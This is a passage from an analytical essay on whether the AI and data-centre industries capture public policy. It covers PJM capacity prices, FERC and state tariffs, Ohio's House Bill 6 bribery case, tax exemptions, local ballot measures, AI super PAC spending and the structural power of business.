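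Suppose the region needs 95,000 megawatts and the highest accepted offer is $50 per megawatt per day. Capacity for the year then costs $1.7 billion. If planners expect data centres to need another 5,000 megawatts, and the highest offer needed to meet that demand is $300, the total rises to $10.95 billion. Demand has risen by about 5%, but the cost is more than six times as high. Only about $550 million of the increase pays for the extra capacity. The other $8.7 billion goes to plants that would have been accepted anyway.

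PJM's actual prices have jumped similarly. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $269.92 for the next. In the latest auction, held in July 2026 for the year starting in June 2028, it reached a price cap of $325, for a total of $16.4 billion, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Peter Cavan of Unison Energy estimates that the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer will probably rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, according to Utility Dive.

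Owners of existing plants have done very well. Constellation expects about $2.2 billion from the latest auction. The same capacity would have earned it about $200 million at the price for 2024. Vistra expects $1.3 billion and Talen $1.2 billion.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that data centres account for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the latest auction and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the combined cost of the last four, BTW Media reports. Data centres pay some of these charges themselves, so the figures do not measure a subsidy from households. Without data centres, the latest auction would still have cost around $10 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for 2024. Plant retirements and stricter rules on how much capacity a plant can claim also pushed prices up. The cap limited the effect of all these factors, including data centres. PJM calculates that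 the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without it.

Most of the demand behind the monitor's figures does not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the costs in the previous auction, in December 2025, and that about $6.2 billion of this was for unfinished data centres. Customers are therefore paying for forecast demand, and utilities supply much of the information used to forecast it.

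High prices are harder to defend because they have not produced many new power plants. The latest auction attracted only about 525 megawatts of new or expanded generation and left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its target. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) blame slow permits, scarce equipment and uncertainty about both future demand and future auction rules. A developer needs decades of income to justify a new plant, but the auction guarantees a price for only one year.

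Plant owners gained from the shortage, but there is little sign that they captured the auction. PJM agreed the price cap with the governors of all 13 of its states, and FERC approved it. The cap cost sellers about $13 billion in the latest auction alone. PJM also found that a few large sellers had enough market power to influence the price, so it limited the prices existing plants could ask for. Investor-owned utilities openly oppose the present system. Their trade association says the system "benefits generation owners", and some utilities want permission to build their own plants, which would go into their rate bases.

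### Evidence that data centres can lower bills

Past prices give some support to the companies' side of the argument. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), by economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, compares American states between 2019 and 2024. Prices after inflation tended to fall where electricity use grew fastest and to rise where it shrank. The Energy Department funds the laboratory, so no technology company paid for the study. The pattern fits the idea that new customers help to pay for the existing grid, which the IEA also says of grids with spare capacity. But cheap electricity attracts data centres, so low prices may explain some of the growth in use. The study also ends before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers' bills in June 2025.

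*Tailored for Scale* (2025), a study that Amazon paid the consultancy E3 to conduct, concluded that the Amazon data centres it examined paid at least as much as it cost to serve them. Readers may discount that finding because Amazon funded it, but E3 had also done modelling for a 2024 report by the Virginia legislature's audit commission, which had no commercial interest in data centres. That report found that data centres in Virginia were then paying their share, but that meeting their expected growth would probably raise costs for everyone, by $14 to $37 a month for a typical Dominion household by 2040, before inflation.

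The Virginia findings are consistent with each other. While a grid has spare capacity, *N* is small and a new customer helps the others. When the utility has to build plants and lines for each new customer, at today's prices for turbines and transformers, *N* grows much faster than *F*. The benefit also depends on the data centre opening on time, using roughly the power it asked for and staying for as long as the equipment lasts. PJM's region no longer has spare capacity, so evidence from 2019 to 2024 is a poor guide to what new customers will do to bills there.

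### FERC and the grid operators in 2026

In June 2026 FERC told the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large loads or change them. The orders followed an October 2025 request from the energy secretary, which drew more than 3,500 pages of comments (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions*, 2026), but the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026).

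The order to PJM included a preliminary finding that other customers could end up paying data centres' transmission costs. FERC proposed two remedies, described in Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). PJM would publish searchable data on the upgrades each large load requires. Each large load would also sign an agreement, backed by financial security, to cover the cost of those upgrades even if it later used less power than planned or never opened. FERC left it to the states to prevent cost shifting among retail customers.

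Consumer advocates from five states replied that this would not solve the problem. PJM's formula would still charge other utilities' customers part of the bill for one data centre, and a state commission can't shift that charge back to another state. Utility Dive's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026) reports that the advocates also expect legal challenges to state protections, since transmission owners and customers are already bringing some.

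PJM's own attempts to deal with the shortage mostly failed. It planned a special purchase of backup capacity for September 2026, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). In early October the Energy Department, which had started the push to connect data centres faster, made a rare filing. It wanted PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled, so that the costs of new generation can be charged to the customers responsible for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

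A day later FERC rejected most of another PJM plan. The plan would have let data centres connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to lose power first during shortages (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC found that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

The grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on 16 November. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review. FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for studying a large load, although that would not have covered power plants. Other operators focused on flexible use, rules for data centres that bring their own supply, and making costs public (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other parties had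 30 days to respond, so the question of who pays was still open in early December.

### State tariffs for large loads

States have moved faster. Many now have large-load tariffs, which replace one-off contracts with published terms and make a data centre pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the power. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves a cluster of data centres around Columbus, proposed one in 2024. In July 2025 the state commission approved a version under which new data centres pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had backed weaker terms. Requests for service then fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13, which suggests many had been speculative.

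Virginia's commission has approved similar terms for Dominion, including 14-year contracts, starting in 2027. According to Lahvis and colleagues, a 2026 New Jersey law directs the state to make data centres bear more of the costs and risks of serving them.

A minimum payment mainly protects other customers if a data centre site sits empty. In the earlier example of the $500 million line, they would lose $62.5 million a year if the data centre never opened. They would lose only about $6 million if the company still had to pay 85% of its expected share and stayed solvent. The tariff does not address capacity prices, which every customer in the region pays, and it applies only within the utility's territory. When AEP Ohio proposed its tariff, neighbouring utilities objected that their customers could still have to help pay for AEP's unneeded lines through PJM's formula.

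### Ohio's House Bill 6

Ohio also provides a proven case of corruption. House Bill 6, a 2019 law, required electricity customers to pay about $1 billion over several years to support two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy. It also subsidised two old coal plants and weakened the state's rules on renewable energy and efficiency.

FirstEnergy and its subsidiary had paid about $60 million to a group that Larry Householder, a state legislator, secretly controlled. Householder used the money to elect allies, who made him speaker of the Ohio House. He then used it to pass the law and defeat a campaign for a referendum on it. FirstEnergy admitted to the scheme in 2021 and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. It also admitted paying $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chair of the state utility commission, in return for favourable treatment. Randazzo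 denied wrongdoing and died before trial. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Customers had even helped to pay for the lobbying. According to Martin and Peskoe, a FERC audit found that FirstEnergy had recorded lobbying costs as ordinary expenses, which put them into its regulated prices. Regulators had not caught this in rate cases, and the auditors found it only after a federal criminal investigation had shown them where to look.

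The scandal predates the AI boom and did not involve data centres, but it shows that a utility was able to buy a law worth many times what it paid. State regulators either failed to notice or, in one case, allegedly helped. Ohio's legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy in 2021, but charges for the coal plants lasted until 2025.

### Bribery, private information and honest disagreement

House Bill 6 meets all four parts of the capture test. Keeping nuclear plants open was a reasonable goal because they produce no carbon emissions, but the plants kept running after the law was repealed, so the $1 billion customers would have paid was unnecessary. FirstEnergy has admitted making the payments. The legislature had failed to pass a similar bailout in 2017, before Householder became speaker, so it is hard to believe the law would have passed without the money. Nobody has produced comparable evidence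 about the prices that data centres pay.

Because of secret contracts and demand forecasts, even an honest regulator may base decisions on figures that only the utility can check. In October and November 2026, the planned purchase of backup capacity in PJM's region shrank from 6,800 megawatts to possibly 630 after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, according to analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If PJM had gone ahead on the earlier numbers, customers could have paid for more than ten times as much capacity.

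A forecast can be badly wrong without being dishonest, because data-centre companies ask several utilities for the same power and planners get more blame for a blackout than for an idle power plant. Still, utilities profit from building for growth, and they chose which numbers to file and which contracts to keep confidential. That answers the third question of the test. The other questions stay open while commissions keep the contracts sealed, because outsiders can't compare the price with the cost. The secrecy itself is easier to judge, because utilities ask for it and customers gain nothing when a commission hides the price from them, even though they might have to cover a shortfall.

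The division of transmission costs looks more like an honest dispute. PJM designed its formula for lines that would benefit the whole region, before anyone expected single customers as large as a city. The result may well be unfair to households in Maryland, but no company had to lobby for it. Similarly, a decision that suits data centres isn't necessarily a favour to the industry. By April 2026 FERC had unanimously refused a request from PJM's market monitor to let PJM add large data centres only when it could serve them reliably. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club had also objected to the request, because they considered it too vague and thought it could make cost shifting harder to prevent.

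An old formula can become a case of capture if companies fight to keep it after it is clearly unfair. FERC's June orders make this easier to detect because the commission put its view of what customers needed on record before the utilities and data-centre companies had responded. If the final rules drop the requirement that large loads pay for their upgrades, the filings will show who asked for the change and what reasons they gave.

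## Data-centre subsidies, local permits and election spending

State legislatures decide whether a data centre pays tax on its servers, and county boards and city councils decide whether a company may build one. Voters can remove these officials more easily than a utility commissioner, which should make them harder to capture. But county board members often work part-time, and they may be dealing with a company whose revenue is thousands of times the county's budget.

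### What a sales-tax exemption costs

Most states tax sales of goods, including many that businesses buy. At a rate of 6%, a company that buys $10 billion of servers for a data centre owes $600 million in sales tax. If the state exempts the servers, it forgoes that revenue. Companies typically replace servers after about five years, so an exemption that covers replacements, as Virginia's does, can cost the state a similar amount each time.

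Virginia's lawmakers created their sales-tax exemption in 2008 for a single county competing for an Apple data centre, according to Cardinal News (2026). Apple chose North Carolina, but the legislature later extended the exemption to the whole state. In the 2025 fiscal year, 56 operators used it on $33.2 billion of equipment and software and saved $1.94 billion in tax, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The department expects that year's investment and jobs to bring in $3.07 billion of other taxes over five years.

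Whether Virginia comes out ahead depends on how much of the investment it would have attracted anyway. Call the other tax revenue *R*, the forgone sales tax *C* and the share of investment that came only because of the exemption *b*. The exemption gains Virginia *bR* and loses it (1 − *b*)*C*, so it raises revenue overall if

*b* > *C*/(*R* + *C*)

The threshold is about 39% on the 2025 figures. Officials assume *b* is 90%, based on a 2019 review by the legislature's auditors, and at that level the exemption easily pays for itself. The department's published comparison shows a smaller gain because it counts all the forgone tax as a cost, even the tax on data centres that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

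Local governments, which tax the buildings and equipment, can expect about $2.08 billion of the $3.07 billion gain, while the state gets $0.99 billion. Bloomberg Government puts the state's own loss from the exemption that year at $1.6 billion. On those numbers, the state breaks even only if *b* is at least 62%, while local governments break even at around 14%. A county board can therefore have good reason to want a data centre that costs the state money.

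The 90% assumption is old, and companies today choose sites largely by how soon they can get power, which an exemption doesn't affect. The operators reported the data themselves, and nobody independently checked it. The state agency that signs the exemption agreements built the model, though outside academics reviewed it. None of this shows that *b* is below 39%, but the people who supplied the evidence had reasons to want a favourable result.

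Good Jobs First is a group that tracks subsidies and wants states to end these exemptions. In April 2025 it counted about $3.1 billion a year in forgone tax across ten states, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). Its newest count, which AutoInformed summarises, includes $2.5 billion for Georgia in fiscal 2026, after the state raised its estimate by 664%. News From The States reports that fourteen states publish no figure. These totals count every dollar of forgone tax as a loss, which is correct only if all the data centres would have come without the exemptions.

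The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) rejects the word "subsidy". It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment, for good reason, and should treat servers the same way. Economists generally agree that a sales tax should fall on final purchases, because a tax on equipment raises the price of whatever the business sells, and customers may then pay tax on that higher price. The argument works well for a state that exempts all business equipment but less well for Virginia, where an operator must first sign an agreement promising a minimum investment and number of jobs, and a dentist who buys a server for the office still pays the tax.

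### Why states bid against each other

Suppose a company will build in one of two similar states. The data centre will bring the chosen state $900 million in other taxes, plus $600 million in sales tax if that state has no exemption. If both states offer the same terms, each has an even chance of being chosen, and if only one offers an exemption, that state wins. On average, a state can expect this much revenue:

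| | The other state has no exemption | The other state has an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | $750 million | $0 |
| Exemption | $900 million | $450 million |

Each state does better with an exemption, whatever the other does. But if both offer one, each can expect $450 million, instead of the $750 million it could expect if neither did, and the company keeps $600 million without changing its plans much. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Virginia's evaluation could therefore be right about Virginia while the country loses, since a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Ohio adds nothing to the national total. The European Union's state-aid rules limit this kind of bidding, but American states have no equivalent.

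Competition between states makes the fourth question of the capture test hard to answer, because a legislature afraid of losing a project might grant an exemption without any lobbying. But companies do lobby. Mathur and Sharma report in *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) that Susan Bourgeois got her first data-centre pitch in a hotel lobby 15 minutes after being appointed to run Louisiana's economic development agency.

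The industry's defence of existing exemptions is more revealing than its role in creating them, because legislators in 2008 could not have known how much AI would raise the cost. By 2025 Virginia's exemption cost about 16 times the initial projection, according to Bloomberg Government. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, has been arguing across the country that states should treat data centres like factories. Virginia's legislature ended its 2026 regular session without a budget because of the dispute over the exemption.

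### Confidentiality agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before telling them who will own a data centre and how much power and water it needs. They have a legitimate reason to do so, since a landowner who learns that Amazon needs a particular field will ask a higher price. But this reason no longer applies once the company has secured the land, and some agreements last until just before the vote on the project or beyond it.

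In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop a newspaper from obtaining figures on Google's water use, which the city treated as a trade secret. During the dispute the city council approved a new water agreement for more Google data centres. The city dropped the case in 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. The agreement may still have been a good one, since Google agreed to pay for new water infrastructure, but residents didn't have the figures to judge it when the council voted.

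Virginia law also prohibits state officials from publishing anything that would identify a company claiming the exemption. Their evaluation leaves out local incentives because the figures are not readily available, so it may miss part of the cost.

A confidentiality agreement at least partly answers the third question of the capture test, because the company asked officials to hide something. It doesn't show that the decision was bad, but it hides the evidence on the other questions. Residents can't compare the company's offer with what a neighbouring county got, and nobody can tell how the council would have voted after an open debate. Whether the secrecy ended before the vote matters more than whether officials signed an agreement.

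### Permits and ballot measures

Despite the secrecy, local opposition has become a serious obstacle to data centres. At least 75 projects worth about $130 billion stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Residents complained about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks. The total overstates how much computing capacity the country lost, because some delayed projects will go ahead, and others might never have found enough money or power.

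On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and supported restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some towns there banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Monterey Park, California, had already banned data centres with 88% of the vote, Fox Business reports in *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

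State governments have moved more cautiously. Ohio's governor has paused new tax exemptions for data centres. Minnesota ended its exemption for the electricity they use but kept the one for servers (Beecher Local, *States pushing back on data center sales tax breaks*, 2026). By April 2026, at least 11 states were considering bills to pause construction (Canary Media, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, 2026). Texas voters elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium, and a US senator, James Talarico, who wants to end the state's exemption (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026), although he can't repeal a state tax exemption from the US Senate.

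A company can sometimes overcome a local refusal by suing. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township, which has about 3,000 residents, and it settled and let them build, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*. The answer to the fourth question is unusually clear in this case, because the officials had voted no before the lawsuit. The answers to the first two are less clear. The developers argued that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. If they were right, they were enforcing Michigan's zoning law, but no court ruled on the argument because the case was settled.

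### The AI industry's election money

AI companies, executives and investors have also tried to influence who makes the decisions, mainly through super PACs. These are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, as Sataua reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

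The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

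The rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. This restriction has limited effect if the gift frees other donations for campaigning. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, though Anthropic disclosed its own gift. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

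The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for large AI developers. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. AI groups spent $27.41 million on the race, $19.26 million supporting Bores and $8.15 million opposing him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Micah Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%.

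Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and the side that spent more than twice as much lost. The result was therefore not a victory for light regulation. A win for Bores would not have been free of private influence either, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could gain from rules that cost its rivals more than they cost itself.

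After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a separate pro-data-centre committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four percentage points.

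### Does money change votes?

Political scientists have long struggled to tell whether contributions change votes, because donors usually support politicians who already agree with them. A bank, for example, may give to a senator because she already votes in its favour. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three-quarters of the tests, contributions had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected one.

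Some studies do find that contributions affect votes. Thomas Stratmann compared how the same House members voted in 1991 and 1998 on letting banks into other financial businesses. Tracking the same members reduces the problem that banks may give to those who already agree with them. An extra $10,000 from banks made a member about 8% more likely to vote in their favour.

The evidence that money buys access is better. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet with them when the office had been told they were donors. Other researchers think lobbyists mostly help their allies, by supplying research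 and draft text that busy legislators would otherwise have to produce. Such help could matter on a technical subject like a tax exemption.

Most of this research concerns donations to candidates, but super PACs can also influence legislators by threatening to spend against them. Sledge describes the super PAC model as a large fund that can punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of a $10 million campaign, the spending figures would not show it. Such threats have not deterred every legislator. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won a seat in the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

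### The campaign to override state AI laws

Leading the Future most wants federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. One set of rules is simpler for a company to follow than fifty, which also benefits the public if the national rules are adequate. If they are weak, preemption removes stronger state rules and puts little in their place. Preemption also affects who inspects AI computing, because some state laws require developers to report on safety.

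Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second Republican attempt that November, which also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order, which can't repeal state laws but created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered "onerous".

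In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, so the industry is further from the law it wanted than it was a year ago.

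Opponents of state rules had more success in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. But the lawsuits may have hastened a retreat that had already begun, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act and legislators had already delayed it once.

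### Are data centres a distraction?

Schneier and Sanders, who write about technology and democracy, argue that fights over data centres may suit AI companies. A company that proposes many sites can tolerate losing some of them. They say local campaigns mostly defeat speculative projects at an early stage, while well-funded projects go ahead, as in Saline. Meanwhile, the companies pursue a much larger gain, the value now created by whole industries such as software and legal services. Schneier and Sanders would rather organisers demanded limits on corporate money in politics, taxes on AI computation and publicly controlled AI.

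Events since Schneier and Sanders published this in July 2026 have weakened the idea that the two causes compete. A candidate in South Carolina used data centres as an argument against AI money. Sledge's interviewees thought the super PACs had pulled back from close races partly because the public disliked the build-out so much. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats local opposition as a proxy for wider worries about AI, which fits these results better. Schneier and Sanders are more convincing about the limits of a local victory. A town that bans data centres may only send the next one to another town, and it has no say over export rules or the inspection of AI models.

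These cases give mixed support to P3, the premise that the industries can move public decisions. Election spending has mostly failed to deliver the candidates or the federal law its donors wanted. It also came largely from AI developers and investors, so it is weak evidence about the influence of chip makers or utilities. With tax exemptions, the industry has the easier task of keeping what it already has. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the better-funded side often failed to change policy and that existing policy usually survived. Exemptions could therefore survive without any lobbying, so the survival of so many is only modest evidence for P3.

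P5, the premise that nobody corrects the result, looks weak where voters can decide directly, as when they backed local restrictions or bans on data centres in November 2026. The premise is stronger for tax exemptions, whose costs 14 states don't publish. Correction can also come too late to recover much money. Virginia's exemption runs until 2035, and the largest investors can qualify to keep it until 2040 or 2050, long after they have replaced the servers they are buying now.

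## Industry power that needs no lobbying

Virginia might keep its tax exemption for servers even if no data-centre company lobbied for it. Legislators could fear losing the next project to Ohio, or the state could already have arranged its power lines and county budgets around the data centres it has. Neither case would be capture, because no company would have put pressure on anyone. The first would be an example of structural power, which a company has whenever a government depends on its investment or services. The second would be an example of technological momentum, the tendency of a large technical system, once built, to keep growing in its established direction.

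### Why governments protect investment

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, made the best-known argument about structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and sharpened it in "The Market as Prison" (1982). It runs roughly as follows:

1. In a market economy, private companies decide most of what gets built, where it goes and how many people to hire.
2. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can rarely order one to invest, so it has to make investment attractive.
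3. Voters blame the government for recessions and unemployment.
4. Officials who want to stay in office therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment, often before anyone complains.
5. If they misjudge, companies cut investment simply because it no longer pays. The government suffers for its policy, although no manager set out to punish it.

A review of Lindblom's book in The New York Review of Books contrasted this with the usual view among liberal political scientists that business was one interest group among many, alongside unions and churches. A church or a company that dislikes a new tax can campaign against it, but the company can also build its next factory somewhere else. *Politics is no Match for Business* finds the same advantage in Tesla's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a large factory.

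Structural power might explain why companies spend so little on politics compared with what they stand to gain. If officials already want to protect investment, a company doesn't need to spend much to persuade them. But small budgets also fit the simpler explanation that lobbying has little effect. American Affairs describes research that treats this spending as closer to consumption than investment, partly because corporate advocacy seems to have limited effect.

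Governments defy business quite often, which is a problem for Lindblom's argument. In the early 1970s Congress passed strict laws on air pollution, water pollution and workplace safety despite strong industry opposition. The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business loses influence when the public thinks the economy can afford regulation, and regains it when growth falters.

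A company's power also depends on whether it can leave. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, 2014) compares how the two governments rescued their banks in 2008. American officials pressed healthy banks to accept public capital they didn't want. The banks gave in because they earned most of their money in the United States and had to live with its regulators. HSBC, a British bank that earned most of its money abroad, could refuse.

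Suppose a state is considering a rule worth $50 million to its residents, but passing it might drive away a data centre worth $900 million to them. The rule is worth passing if the chance of losing the data centre is below about 5.6%. Legislators can't observe that chance, and the data centre's owner has an incentive to exaggerate it, so a false threat to leave may work as well as a real one.

### How much American growth depends on AI

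The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision from the first estimate of 3.4% partly to the AI build-out. A president who caused a slump in AI investment might therefore seem to risk much of the country's growth.

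The loss to American production would be smaller than the investment itself, because much of the equipment is imported. If a company cancels a $10 billion data centre that would have used $6 billion of imported chips and servers, American production falls by about $4 billion, and Taiwan, South Korea and other exporters lose the rest.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve Board economists, estimates AI's contribution to economic growth after imports. It adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that, by this measure, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports offset all but 0.14 points. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution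 was 0.73 points, about a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports offset roughly the whole contribution of computers and software, but it leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations.

These estimates are rough because the national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Soto and colleagues had to include ordinary office computers and business software. Estimates that don't subtract imports can be much higher. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that information-processing equipment and software drove 92% of growth in early 2025, according to the news site Mugglehead.

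Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, says the build-out takes construction workers and equipment away from other projects, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Some of that work would presumably return if companies built fewer data centres. But Baker also thinks rising share prices, driven largely by AI, have encouraged people to spend more. A fall in those prices could hurt the economy even where the cancelled equipment would have been imported.

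Structural power depends more on what officials believe they would lose than on what they would actually lose. In November 2025 President Trump said that AI investment was making the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that a patchwork of state rules could slow it down. His administration also largely exempted AI equipment from its broad tariffs, Axios reports, although AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. The administration may well have been protecting investment, but it may also have been responding to lobbying, since AI companies wanted both the exemptions and a national law to override state rules.

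Congress was less accommodating. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws in July 2025, right after the six months in which Furman's figure was 92%. Such a lopsided vote suggests that dependence on AI investment does not determine policy by itself.

### Threats to move abroad

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the act in 2024, and OpenAI stayed. The threat was weak because the act covers companies that sell in the EU, wherever their servers are, so OpenAI could have avoided it only by giving up its customers there.

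A company can more plausibly threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere than to move one it has already built. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that mining and oil companies had the most bargaining power before they invested. Once a mine was open, the company couldn't move it, so the host government could demand better terms, a shift Vernon called the obsolescing bargain. A data centre's building and grid connection are just as hard to move as a mine, but its owner replaces the servers about every five years and can put the new ones somewhere else. The host therefore gains some bargaining power after construction, but less than it would over a mine.

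The United States also has some control over whether American companies can avoid its rules by moving abroad. Since 2023 companies have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, two of the countries keenest to host large data centres. An American company that wanted to move there to avoid American rules would therefore need the US government's permission to bring in the chips.

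Smaller countries are more exposed. Ireland gets a large share of its corporation tax from a few American technology and drug companies. When the European Commission ordered it in 2016 to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, the Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money, because it worried about its reputation with investors. Yet the government was willing to frustrate the technology industry when the alternative was a risk of blackouts. From about 2022, Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin because it doubted that the grid could supply them.

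### Governments as customers and shareholders

A government can also depend on a company's services. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of SpaceX, whose owner, Elon Musk, had fallen out with him. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed the contracts and concluded that most were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to cut. SpaceX didn't need to lobby for that result, because no other company could do most of the work. So far, governments depend less on any single AI developer, because several sell similar models.

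The federal government has also become a shareholder in chip companies, taking about 10% of Intel in August 2025. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Intel gave up the stake in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already won. Documents from a lawsuit that Intel shareholder Richard Paisner brought against the board and the Commerce Department suggest that officials told Intel the stake was not negotiable, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

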